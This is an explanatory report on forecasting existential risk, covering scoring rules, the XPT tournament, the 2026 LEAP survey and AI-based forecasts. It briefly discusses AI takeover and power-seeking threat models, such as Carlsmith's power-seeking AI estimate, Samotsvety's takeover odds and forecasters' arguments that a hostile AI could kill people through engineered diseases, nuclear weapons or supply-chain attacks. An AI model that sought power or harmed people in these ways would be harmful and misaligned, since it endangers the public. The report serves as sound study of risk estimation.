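# Judging existential risk: forecasts, question wording, explanations and their use in policy

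## What is an existential-risk forecast, and how are forecasts scored?

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers study dangers such as nuclear war, pandemics, artificial intelligence (AI) and extreme climate change. An existential-risk forecast is someone's estimate of the probability of such an outcome by a stated date, for example a 1% chance that humanity dies out before 2100. People who advise governments rely on these forecasts to set priorities, although nobody can check the forecasts before the priorities have to be set.

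### Extinction, existential catastrophe and catastrophe

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would either wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. The second half covers disasters that leave survivors, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, gives three examples. A nuclear war or pandemic could reduce humanity to a small population that lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced civilisation. An oppressive regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Climate change could permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support.

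According to Greaves, humanity will die out eventually whatever it does, so the catastrophe would be dying out early. It need not be a catastrophe if intelligent, sentient successors replaced *Homo sapiens*. She adds that philosophers disagree about whether early extinction would be enormously bad, partly because they disagree about whether the absence of future happy people counts as a loss.

The broad definition makes for poor forecasting questions. If a dictatorship took over the world in 2060, an observer a few years later could not be certain it was permanent, and so might be unable to tell whether an existential catastrophe had happened. A death toll is much easier to establish, so most studies ask only about extinction. Their figures are minimum estimates of existential risk, since anyone who gives extinction a 1% chance should give existential catastrophe at least 1%.

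Many studies also ask about "catastrophe", a lesser disaster, but their thresholds vary widely. *Extinction of the human species* lists two. Bostrom and Milan Ćirković proposed ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of damage, while the Global Challenges Foundation uses 10% of the world's population. The Second World War, with roughly 60 million dead, passes the first threshold but falls well short of the second. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022 with 169 participants, defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, thought it unclear whether anything in recorded history would qualify.

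### The probability of something that can happen only once

Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) reviewed 67 published estimates in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. They began by separating two notions of probability. On the frequentist view, a probability reflects how often something has happened in repeated observations. This works tolerably well for asteroid impacts, which have left a long record. On the Bayesian or subjective view, a probability is a degree of belief. A person starts with a prior estimate and revises it as evidence arrives. Human extinction has no observed frequency, so a forecast of it has to be subjective. A forecaster who gives it a 1% probability considers it about as likely as drawing the only black ball from an urn that also holds 99 white ones. Two people can give different numbers from the same evidence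 without either making a logical mistake, which is why Beard and colleagues want forecasters to explain their reasons.

Evidence about existential risk is so thin that the starting estimate keeps much of its influence, whereas in most sciences the evidence soon outweighs it. Historical data and simple models are of limited help. Beard and colleagues describe a model that estimates the chance that experiments on modified influenza viruses will cause a pandemic by multiplying the probability of a laboratory infection by the probability of a biosecurity failure. Two sets of researchers applied this model to the same risk and got results that differed by a factor of more than ten million. The historical record also cannot include any disaster that would have prevented humans from existing, because nobody would have been there to record it.

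Forecasts can also change the risks they describe, since a high estimate may alarm a government into acting to lower the risk. Beard and colleagues generally assume that people will keep reducing a risk about as much as they were when it was assessed.

### Tournaments, superforecasters and calibration

A single outcome is very weak evidence of a forecaster's skill. Events with a 1% chance do sometimes happen, and a person who called one unlikely may have judged it well. Fair assessment therefore requires many questions, which a forecasting tournament provides. The organisers write questions with clear criteria and a deadline, and participants state probabilities and revise them as news comes in. The organisers then resolve each question (settle it by its stated criteria) and score the forecasts.

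The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the earliest geopolitical tournaments, with experts as forecasters, and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recalls that the more prominent experts tended to be less accurate. Accuracy fell fastest among "hedgehogs", people who fit events to one big theory, when they forecast five years ahead in their own specialism. Tetlock blamed slow feedback, which left these experts free to follow the theory instead of the data. In similar tests, people have repeatedly struggled to beat simple formulas that extrapolate from the past.

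IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, later oversaw about a decade of tournaments. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, became known through them with the help of superforecasters, generalists who had ranked among the most accurate participants in earlier tournaments on short-run questions. Karger and colleagues describe superforecasters as incremental forecasters who keep updating their beliefs over short horizons, so their record bears directly only on near-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes them as accurate "over short time horizons", which a reader who had consulted the full XPT report put at zero to two years. Tournaments on existential risk usually include both superforecasters and domain experts, who specialize in a field such as biosecurity or nuclear policy and need no forecasting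 record.

Calibration is one part of accuracy. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that events given 10% happen about 10% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who announces a 30% chance every morning is well calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Calibration is very hard to verify for probabilities near zero. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% probability on each of 100 independent questions. The chance that none of the events happens is 37% if the correct probability is 1% and 90% if it is 0.1%, so seeing no events would be consistent with either.

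### The Brier and logarithmic rules

Tournaments turn forecasts into scores with a proper scoring rule, a formula under which forecasters do best, on average, by reporting what they believe. Two such rules dominate. Let f be the probability that a forecaster gave to whatever actually happened. If she said 10% and the event occurred, f is 0.1; if it did not occur, f is 0.9. In the form that Karger and colleagues use, the rules are:

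Brier score = 2(1 − f)², from 0 (best) to 2 (worst)

Logarithmic score = ln(f), from 0 (best) to minus infinity (worst)

The 2 in the Brier rule comes from adding the squared errors for both possible outcomes, as *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) explains. If a forecaster gave probability f to the outcome that happened, the error is 1 − f for each outcome. Three forecasts of an unlikely event score as follows.

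| Forecast | Brier, event occurs | Log, event occurs | Brier, no event | Log, no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0000 | −∞ | 0.0000 | 0.000 |
| 1% | 1.9602 | −4.605 | 0.0002 | −0.010 |
| 10% | 1.6200 | −2.303 | 0.0200 | −0.105 |

When the event occurs, the Brier rule gives forecasts of 0 and 1% scores that differ by only 0.04 on a scale that runs to 2. A forecast of one in a million would score 1.999996. Under the log rule, every tenfold cut in the forecast probability f lowers the score by another 2.3 points, without limit. At f = 0 the score is minus infinity, and no run of good forecasts afterwards can repair the average, whereas a forecaster scored by the Brier rule can recover from the same error.

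Both rules are nonetheless proper, which can be shown for the Brier rule with some algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is q and reports p. Her expected penalty is 2q(1 − p)² + 2(1 − q)p², which rearranges to 2(p − q)² + 2q(1 − q). Her report affects only the first term, which is zero only when p equals q, so she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. The same expression shows why the Brier rule barely separates probabilities near zero, since misreporting adds only twice the squared difference between belief and report. If she believes 1%, reporting either 0% or 2% adds 0.0002 to her expected penalty. Under the log rule, reporting 2% adds about 0.003, and reporting 0% makes the expected penalty infinite.

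*The problem with the Brier score* bases its objection on this property. If the true chance of an event is one in ten, the Brier score favours a forecast of zero over a forecast of one in four, since zero is closer in absolute terms. The paper goes too far in concluding that the Brier score "cannot be trusted" to pick the better of two forecasts. A proper score guarantees only that the correct probability beats every other on average. Which of two wrong forecasts is worse depends on what the forecast is for. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) suggests the log score where an alarm depends on the forecast and overconfidence could lead to deaths, and the Brier score where overconfidence is less dangerous. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) recommends the log score to anyone who needs to tell very low probabilities from extremely low ones. By either criterion,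 existential risk calls for the log score, and Karger and colleagues choose it.

Some critics find the log score's infinite penalty too harsh, as *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) records. Capping the penalty, however, stops the rule from rewarding honest reports of very small probabilities, which existential-risk forecasts often involve. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, examines a log score that treats any probability below 0.001 as 0.001. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of an event is 1 in 2,000. If the event happens, she gets the same score whether she reported 1 in 2,000 or zero. If it does not happen, zero scores slightly better. She should therefore report zero, which means the capped rule is no longer proper. By the same calculation, anyone whose honest figure is below about 0.27% would score better on average by reporting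 zero, and many forecasts of extinction from a single cause are that low.

Some scholars want scores to penalise underestimating an existential risk more than overestimating it, because underestimating is arguably much worse. Karger and colleagues argue that this would lead forecasters to inflate their numbers and would damage the field's credibility, and that policymakers can give extra weight to the worse error once they have unbiased forecasts. Their position seems right for measurement, though it leaves policymakers with the difficult step of deciding how much weight to give. A proper scoring rule removes one reason for forecasters to report something other than their best judgement, but that judgement may still be poor.

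### Why existential risk defeats ordinary tournaments

A question about extinction by 2100 will resolve after many of today's forecasters have died, and if extinction happens, nobody will be left to score the forecasts. Only the table's two "no event" columns can therefore ever apply to an extinction question, and in both the best possible score goes to a forecast of 0%. The log rule's unlimited penalty for wrongly forecasting 0% works only for events that people would survive to score, such as smaller catastrophes or short-run warning signs.

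Low probabilities are also hard to score and to estimate. If no extinction occurs, the scores of a forecaster who said 1% and one who said 0.1% differ by only 0.009 on the log scale, although their estimates imply a tenfold difference in expected deaths. Karger and colleagues cite a finding by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky that people give tiny probabilities too much weight when a question draws attention to them and otherwise tend to ignore them. A Forecasting Research Institute employee, commenting in a personal capacity on the XPT announcement, called low-probability forecasting "very little studied". After the tournament, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) acknowledged in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that there are limits to what even skilled forecasters can achieve with rare or unprecedented events.

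A minister would need more than an accurate probability to decide what to do. She would also want to know why the risk is, for example, 3% rather than 0.3%, and which of the measures she is considering would reduce it. First-generation forecasting tournaments did not reward forecasters for giving explanations or advice.

In a 2022 paper, Karger (an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago), Atanasov and Tetlock start from these gaps. They argue that tournaments are seldom both rigorous and relevant, because questions that resolve soon may have little bearing on long-run risk, while the most important ones take decades to resolve. They make four proposals. First, forecasters would be rewarded for predicting the forecasts of another skilled group, a method called reciprocal scoring, which gives feedback within days. Second, teams would compete to write better questions, arranged in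 conditional trees that link a distant risk to earlier events. Third, teams would exchange explanations and earn credit only for those that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Fourth, forecasters would estimate how much particular policies would reduce a risk. To illustrate the possible benefit, they imagine a 10% risk of extinction that ordinary expert advice would lower to 8%. With all four improvements, it would fall to 5.7%. They calculated that figure by multiplying together assumed gains of 20%, 25%, 10% and 30%, which they call "guesswork".

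Tetlock's team soon began recruiting for a trial, which became the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). The notice, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, invited people to join superforecasters and subject-matter experts in forecasting threats related to AI, biosecurity, climate and nuclear war, over periods from under three years to more than thirty.

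## How likely do forecasters, experts and the public think a catastrophe is?

In the XPT, which ran from June to October 2022, superforecasters and domain experts answered the same questions about extinction and catastrophe. Economists have since used the tournament's estimates in models. Two newer projects, a survey of people and a set of forecasts by AI systems, cover a disaster of the same size.

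### How the XPT worked

About half of the tournament's 169 participants were superforecasters and the rest were experts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. A post that the institute wrote with Rose Hadshar repeats these numbers, but a table in the post lists answers from 88 superforecasters on the AI questions. The institute seems to have swapped the two numbers, so there were probably 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Most of the experts worked in university departments, research laboratories or think tanks, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

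Participants made their forecasts in four stages. They first worked alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, where they discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated the questions and submitted new forecasts. Participants made final revisions in the fourth stage, which closed on 31 October. Neither group changed the other's forecasts much, so their final medians remained distinct.

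The tournament had 59 questions. The long-run ones asked for the probability of a catastrophe or of extinction by 2030, 2050 and 2100, from particular causes and from all causes together. A catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity, and extinction included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Dozens of other questions covered nearer events. The organisers left questions about the risk of catastrophe or extinction from pathogens out of the main tournament, because some funders feared that the discussion might spread dangerous information. They put those questions in a later survey, which most participants answered once and without debate.

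For forecasts about dates after 2030, the organisers used reciprocal scoring, in which each forecaster predicted the answers of both the experts and the superforecasters. They also gave prizes for good written explanations.

### The 2022 estimates

Karger gave the totals for all causes in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Hadshar and the institute reported the forecasts for AI.

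| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts | Which experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% | All fields |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% | All fields |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% | AI specialists |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% | AI specialists |

"Expert" has two meanings in this table. The totals come from all the project's experts, whatever their field, while the AI figures come from only 29 or 30 AI specialists. The totals and the AI figures are easy to confuse. Later in the same interview, Karger, speaking from memory, gave 6% and 1% as the forecasts of extinction from AI, but these are the totals for all causes.

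Experts thought a catastrophe was about twice as likely as superforecasters did, and extinction six times as likely. Karger noted that the experts' extinction figure was roughly in line with earlier academic work, but that nobody had asked superforecasters before. He also warned that both groups' numbers could be too high or too low, because very low probabilities are hard to elicit.

The superforecasters' medians for 2100 differ greatly by cause:

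| Cause | Catastrophe | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 0.074% |
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Natural pathogens | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Other natural causes | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| Any cause, asked separately | 9.05% | 1% |

Superforecasters rated nuclear war the most likely cause of a catastrophe, but AI the most likely cause of extinction by a factor of five. They thought an AI catastrophe was more likely to go on to kill nearly everyone. Dividing the median extinction forecast by the median catastrophe forecast suggests, roughly, that superforecasters expected one in six AI catastrophes to end in extinction, compared with one in 54 nuclear catastrophes, and that AI specialists expected one in four AI catastrophes to do so. A government that wants to prevent hundreds of millions of deaths would therefore rank these dangers differently from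 one that wants to prevent extinction, even if both accepted every number in the table.

Superforecasters' estimates for the separate causes add up to less than their estimates of total risk. For catastrophe the sum is about 8%, close to the 9% they gave when asked directly. For extinction it is 0.47%, less than half of their direct answer. They may have been allowing for causes missing from the list, including ones nobody has thought of. Medians of separate questions also need not add up, because the median forecaster usually differs from one question to the next.

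### How the gap changes with the date

AI specialists and superforecasters differed most, in relative terms, in their AI forecasts for the nearest date. The specialists gave extinction from AI by 2030 a probability of 0.02%, which is 200 times the superforecasters' 0.0001%. The ratio fell to 37 for 2050 (1.1% against 0.03%) and to eight for 2100. The gap in percentage points grew over the same period, since both groups expected the risk to accumulate.

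In the survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would arrive by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their median for extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the AI specialists raised theirs from 2% to 6%. The specialists' median was still six times as high, so disagreement about when AGI will arrive explains only part of the gap. For extinction by 2200, under the same assumption, the medians were 3% and 7%. The survey defined extinction less precisely than the tournament had, so small differences between their results should carry little weight.

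A later project, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, found something similar among people chosen for their opposing views. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 about 20 percentage points higher than the sceptics, who thought it very unlikely. For the next thousand years, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. The long-range question covered a wider set of bad outcomes, including the loss of half the population along with a large fall in wellbeing, which could account for some of the agreement. Even so, the sceptics plainly did not think AI harmless, and much of their disagreement with the worried group was about timing.

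Teams in the XPT had to summarise the arguments behind their numbers, and on AI they mainly discussed whether sufficiently advanced systems would arrive soon enough and how they could kill so many people. Forecasters with low estimates argued that the logistics would be difficult, because millions of people live in remote places, an AI system would gain little from the effort of reaching them, and humans would defend themselves. Those with high estimates listed possible means, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains, and argued that a hostile system might need to succeed only once. The logistical argument is a much stronger reason to doubt extinction than to doubt the death of one person in ten. This fits the results, since the two groups differed more over extinction than over catastrophe.

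### Disagreement within each group

A median leaves out a great deal when forecasts are very uneven. Suppose nine people put a risk at 0.1% and a tenth person puts it at 30%. The median is 0.1%, but the mean is about 3%. Neither is wrong, but a minister who heard only one would have a poor idea of what the ten people thought.

In the XPT, too, forecasts varied widely within each group, so the label "expert" or "superforecaster" is a weak guide to what any one person believes about AI. Hadshar and the institute give separate medians for the participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts. The five AI specialists among them had a median of 0.24% for extinction from AI by 2100, so at least three specialists gave estimates below the superforecasters' median of 0.38%. Half of all the specialists gave 3% or more. The 16 superforecasters who were best at predicting others' forecasts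 had a median of 0.088%, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters.

Some participants apparently put the chance of extinction at zero. A commenter on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* wondered whether rounding or the answer form had produced these entries, and objected that nobody can be infinitely confident that humans will survive. A single zero also makes the geometric mean zero, because that mean is calculated by multiplying the forecasts together and taking the appropriate root. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* therefore excludes zeros from its averages, which removes the most sceptical answers.

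Karger and colleagues found in their 2025 journal paper that people strongly worried about AI made particularly extreme long-run forecasts, but not short-run ones. Karger also said in the interview that participants' beliefs about different risks were correlated. One possible reason is that people apply a general view of how fragile civilisation is to each danger, in which case their estimates for nuclear war and AI partly reflect the same judgement.

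### The 2026 survey of experts, superforecasters and the public

The XPT closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so its AI forecasts predate most of the systems people now use. The most recent survey figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the general public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) lists computer scientists, economists and technologists among the panel's experts.

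The ninth wave ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. It used almost the same definition of a catastrophe as the XPT, the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The institute asked for conditional forecasts, meaning the probability of an outcome given that some other event occurs. In the "slow" scenario, AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the "rapid" one, AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports these medians for experts:

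| AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The increase in risk is roughly fivefold by 2050 and by 2100, which is the figure the institute uses in its summary, but more than twelvefold by 2030. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether a disaster would ever grow so large, since some expected smaller accidents to lead to protective rules first.

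Each row assumes a scenario, so neither is an overall forecast. A reader who gave the rapid scenario a 25% chance and the slow one 75% would arrive at a 4% risk by 2100 (a quarter of 10% plus three-quarters of 2%). Someone convinced that progress will be rapid would say 10%. Quoting 10% as "what experts think" would therefore mislead unless the quote also said that the figure assumes rapid progress.

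The median expert put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of each respondent's total risk that came from AI. The median share was about two-thirds in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Some respondents argued that AI will soon be so involved in every other danger that a catastrophe without it is hard to imagine, while others thought the remaining dangers were substantial. A rough calculation supports the second group. If the 2% risk from AI in the slow scenario is about 30% of the total, the total is near 7%, which leaves about 5% for everything else. The rapid scenario also leaves 5%. On these figures, the experts expected faster AI progress to add risk from AI without making the other dangers much worse.

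The institute's summary of the wave gives only the experts' medians for these large catastrophes, but it compares all three groups on a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave this a 70% probability, the median expert 62% and the median member of the public 35%. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks.

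Superforecasters were the most worried group here, although they were the least worried in the XPT. The samples and years differ, but the result is evidence against the idea that superforecasters simply dismiss danger from AI. They seem to doubt that a serious accident would lead to hundreds of millions of deaths. The public's 35% figure doesn't show how likely it thinks extinction is. People who think a small disaster is unlikely should think a large one is even less likely, but answers to surveys about extinction risk depend so much on wording that this can't be assumed.

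Wave 9 also touched on lasting oppression, a part of existential risk that death tolls don't measure. The Economist Intelligence Unit's index currently rates two of the ten largest economies, China and Russia, as authoritarian. The median expert saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the other eight would join them by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. When the forecast didn't assume rapid progress, the median expert and superforecaster both expected the number of authoritarian countries in the group to stay about the same. Countries can recover from authoritarian rule, so such a shift would be at most an early stage of an existential catastrophe. The same experts nonetheless considered it many times more likely than a deadly AI catastrophe by 2050.

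### Forecasts made by AI systems

The Automatic AI Risks Outlook (AIRO), a new project involving Tetlock, uses AI systems as forecasters. The systems estimate the chance that AI will cause losses of various sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. Tim Harford, who described the project in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, sees an advantage in this range because people can observe the smaller losses and perhaps learn something from them about the larger ones.

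Harford reports that the systems put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. The XPT, LEAP and AIRO all use a threshold of about a tenth of humanity, so their figures for AI can share a table:

| Forecasters | Year | By 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPT superforecasters | 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% |
| XPT AI specialists | 2022 | 0.35% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 2026 | 0.08% | 1% |
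| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 2026 | 1% | 5% |
| AIRO's AI systems | 2026 | Below 0.5% | Below 5% |

The forecasts in the 2030 column cover about eight years for XPT forecasters but less than five for LEAP experts, so equal numbers would imply that the LEAP experts, forecasting in 2026, saw a higher yearly risk. AIRO's upper limits are too loose to show whether its systems agree more with the superforecasters or with the specialists.

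AIRO's AI systems put the chance of a catastrophe of any kind by 2050 at 8.5%, compared with 3.85% from the XPT's superforecasters. If the risk were constant over time, these figures would mean about 0.37% a year for AIRO and 0.14% for the superforecasters. The XPT experts' 2022 estimate of 20% by 2100 would mean about 0.29% a year, which is also lower than AIRO's. The risk from AI could account for most of the difference between AIRO and the superforecasters. Harford gives only an upper limit of 5% for AIRO's estimate of that risk. If the estimate is close to 5%, about 3.5 percentage points remain for other causes, little more than the 3.1 that remain after subtracting the superforecasters' 0.73% for AI from their total. If the estimate is well below 5%, AI's share of the difference could be smaller.

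### Figures that do not measure the same thing

Published estimates of "existential risk" or "P(doom)" (the probability of doom) often describe different events. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) presents the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in six, among the most quoted, as the probability of extinction by 2100. Hadshar and the institute note that Ord was estimating the probability that humanity's long-term potential is destroyed by 2120, which could happen without extinction. These differences would probably make his figure higher than the XPT superforecasters' 1% even if he agreed with them about extinction, but they could hardly account for the whole gap.

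Estimates also tend to be higher when the threshold for a catastrophe is lower. Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who studies AI risk, estimated a risk of about 14% by 2070. He multiplied four probabilities: 65% that it becomes feasible to build dangerously capable AI systems, 80% that people have strong incentives to build them, 40% that safe versions are much harder to make, and 65% that some of these systems then seek power with very harmful results. Hadshar and the institute list this figure beside forecasts that a tenth of humanity will die, but Carlsmith's last step requires only about a trillion dollars of damage. Their table gives his estimate for extinction-level outcomes as 5%. The 272 experts in the study behind *New paper* judged the chance of a still smaller event, with a million deaths or $100 billion of losses.

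Thirteen members of Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, gave a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human ones, takes over by 2100. Their question excluded futures in which some other catastrophe comes first. A takeover might leave most people alive, so their answer does not directly contradict the superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction, but it shows that some experienced forecasters are very worried about AI.

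*The Economics of p(doom)* reports that in March 2026 the mean forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter forecasts, was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with about three percentage points of that from AI. A few very high forecasts can pull up a mean, whereas the XPT and LEAP figures are medians, so comparing the 5% with the superforecasters' 1% would exaggerate any real difference between the two groups.

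### Who was in each sample

None of these panels is a random sample of the people who know most about existential risk, and it is hard to say what such a sample would be. Someone who considers extinction from AI absurd is unlikely to spend a career studying it, so specialists will tend to be worried even if studying it makes nobody more worried. The XPT probably strengthened this tendency, because its recruiters asked interested people to begin by answering questions about their views on existential risk, and the work then took dozens of hours.

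Selection may push superforecasters the other way, toward underestimating unprecedented events, because they earned the title on short-run questions, where expecting little to change is often a good strategy. Hadshar and the institute also point out that superforecasters are a fairly small social group whose members have discussed forecasts with one another a lot. If they share the same habits of thought, 88 superforecasters provide less independent evidence than 88 strangers would.

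Even a small change in who answers can move a median. After the tournament, 78 of the 88 superforecasters replied to a survey. The tournament forecasts of those 78 had a median of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with 0.38% for all 88. Among AI specialists, the 21 who replied had a median of 2%, compared with 3% for all 29. The medians differ only because they include different numbers of people, as the individual forecasts are the same. A difference of this size between two surveys is therefore no evidence that opinion has shifted.

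LEAP recruited more widely than the XPT, and economists who study AI's effect on jobs have less reason than extinction specialists to start out believing in extreme risk. LEAP's experts gave a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 assuming rapid progress, lower than the 12% that the XPT's AI specialists gave without that assumption. AI advanced a great deal between the two surveys, so the most natural explanation for the lower figure is that they reached different kinds of expert. AI Impacts has surveyed an even broader group of AI researchers, although those who find the subject interesting may be more likely to reply.

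AIRO avoids the problem of recruiting volunteers but has a related one, because AI systems learn from published text and people who are alarmed about AI write a good deal of it. The systems may also have been trained on earlier forecasts, including the XPT's. If so, their agreement with those forecasts would add little evidence.

Individuals who announce their own estimates are the least representative. Harford mentions Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, who wrote in 2026 that he saw a more than 10% chance of AI killing all humans within a decade. The AI specialists in the XPT gave a median estimate of 1.1% for extinction from AI by 2050. Hubinger may have better information than the specialists had in 2022, but news coverage favours people with alarming numbers, so a politician who follows the debate through the press will hear from them far more often than from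 specialists near the median.

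## Are people and AI systems with good track records better judges of existential risk?

When estimates of the same risk differ eightfold, as the XPT's did for extinction from AI, an adviser might reasonably trust whoever has forecast best in the past. Some of the tournament's short-run questions have now resolved, so researchers can check whether its most accurate participants differ from the others on long-run risk. An older set of forecasts covers a full 25 years. An adviser could now also consider trusting AI systems, some of which roughly match top human forecasters on ordinary questions.

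### How the XPT's short-run forecasts turned out

By mid-2025 the organisers could settle 38 of the XPT's questions and score the 2022 forecasts on them. These questions covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and progress in AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* counts 172 questions in total, presumably because it counts each date and part of the tournament's 59 questions separately.

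Superforecasters and domain experts were about equally accurate, even though the experts were scored on questions in their own fields. The most accurate group of participants scored only 0.18 standard deviations better than the least accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. Educated members of the public did far worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, which would put them at about the 3rd percentile of the tournament. Some of that gap may be due to the long hours that XPT participants put in.

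Individual participants nevertheless failed to beat two rules that require no knowledge of the subject. One predicts that nothing will change, and the other that the current trend will continue. The institute explains that many questions were about unlikely events, which didn't happen, or about quantities that change slowly. The no-change rule's success doesn't justify using it for existential risk, because it would always put the chance of extinction at zero.

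The median of many forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by roughly one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, but they did not beat the trend rule. Taking a median cancels errors in different directions, so it doesn't help when most forecasters make the same mistake.

### AI underestimated, clean technology overestimated

The forecasters did make shared mistakes, most clearly about AI. The tournament had asked about scores on three standard tests of language models: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long passages of text). It had also asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The two groups had given the actual outcomes these probabilities:

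| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

On climate technology, participants erred in the other direction. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the median expert $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year. The median superforecaster had expected 32 times as much (0.32 million tonnes), and the median expert 60 times as much (0.60 million).

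In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters. This made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about hydrogen and carbon capture, which may help explain why the two groups were similarly accurate overall. People may choose a speciality partly because they expect it to transform the world, and they will sometimes be right. Advisers would reach opposite conclusions about whether specialists deserve more trust depending on whether they looked only at the AI questions or only at the climate questions.

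### Short-run accuracy and beliefs about 2100

The institute also divided participants into four groups by short-run accuracy and compared their estimates of the risks by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and these estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Giving more weight to the most accurate participants would therefore do little to settle whether the superforecasters or the experts are closer to the truth.

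This null result rules out a strong link between short-run accuracy and either camp's view, but it could easily have missed a modest one. Thirty-eight questions, several of them on closely related subjects, give an imprecise measure of skill, which pulls any correlation toward zero. The participants were also unusually able and differed little in accuracy, which makes a correlation harder to detect.

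More of the tournament's questions will resolve in 2030, which will extend the test to forecasts made about eight years ahead. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. Other questions cover global temperature, casualties from nuclear weapons and the number of international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths. Both groups expected about two such emergencies.

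### How many outcomes it takes to judge a tiny probability

Even if forecasters had perfect records on ordinary questions, their estimates of existential risk would be hard to check because the probabilities are so small. In the XPT, the median AI specialist gave extinction from AI by 2100 a 3% chance and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38%. If 3% were correct and the risk recurred in independent cases, as house fires do, the chance of escaping 99 times in a row would be 0.97⁹⁹, or about 5%, so it would take 99 cases to have a 95% chance of seeing the event even once.

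One event in 99 cases would still not be decisive, because if the correct rate were 0.38%, the chance of at least one event would be 1 − 0.9962⁹⁹, or about 31%. Humanity has only one case to observe. If someone considers the two estimates equally plausible and the world then reaches 2100 without extinction from AI, their confidence in the lower estimate should rise only from 50% to 50.7%, by Bayes' rule.

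Scoring rules do not remove the problem. If 3% is correct, a forecaster who says 0.38% incurs an average penalty, compared with someone who says 3%, of

Logarithmic rule: 0.03 × ln(0.03/0.0038) + 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.9962) ≈ 0.036

Brier rule: 2 × (0.03 − 0.0038)² ≈ 0.0014

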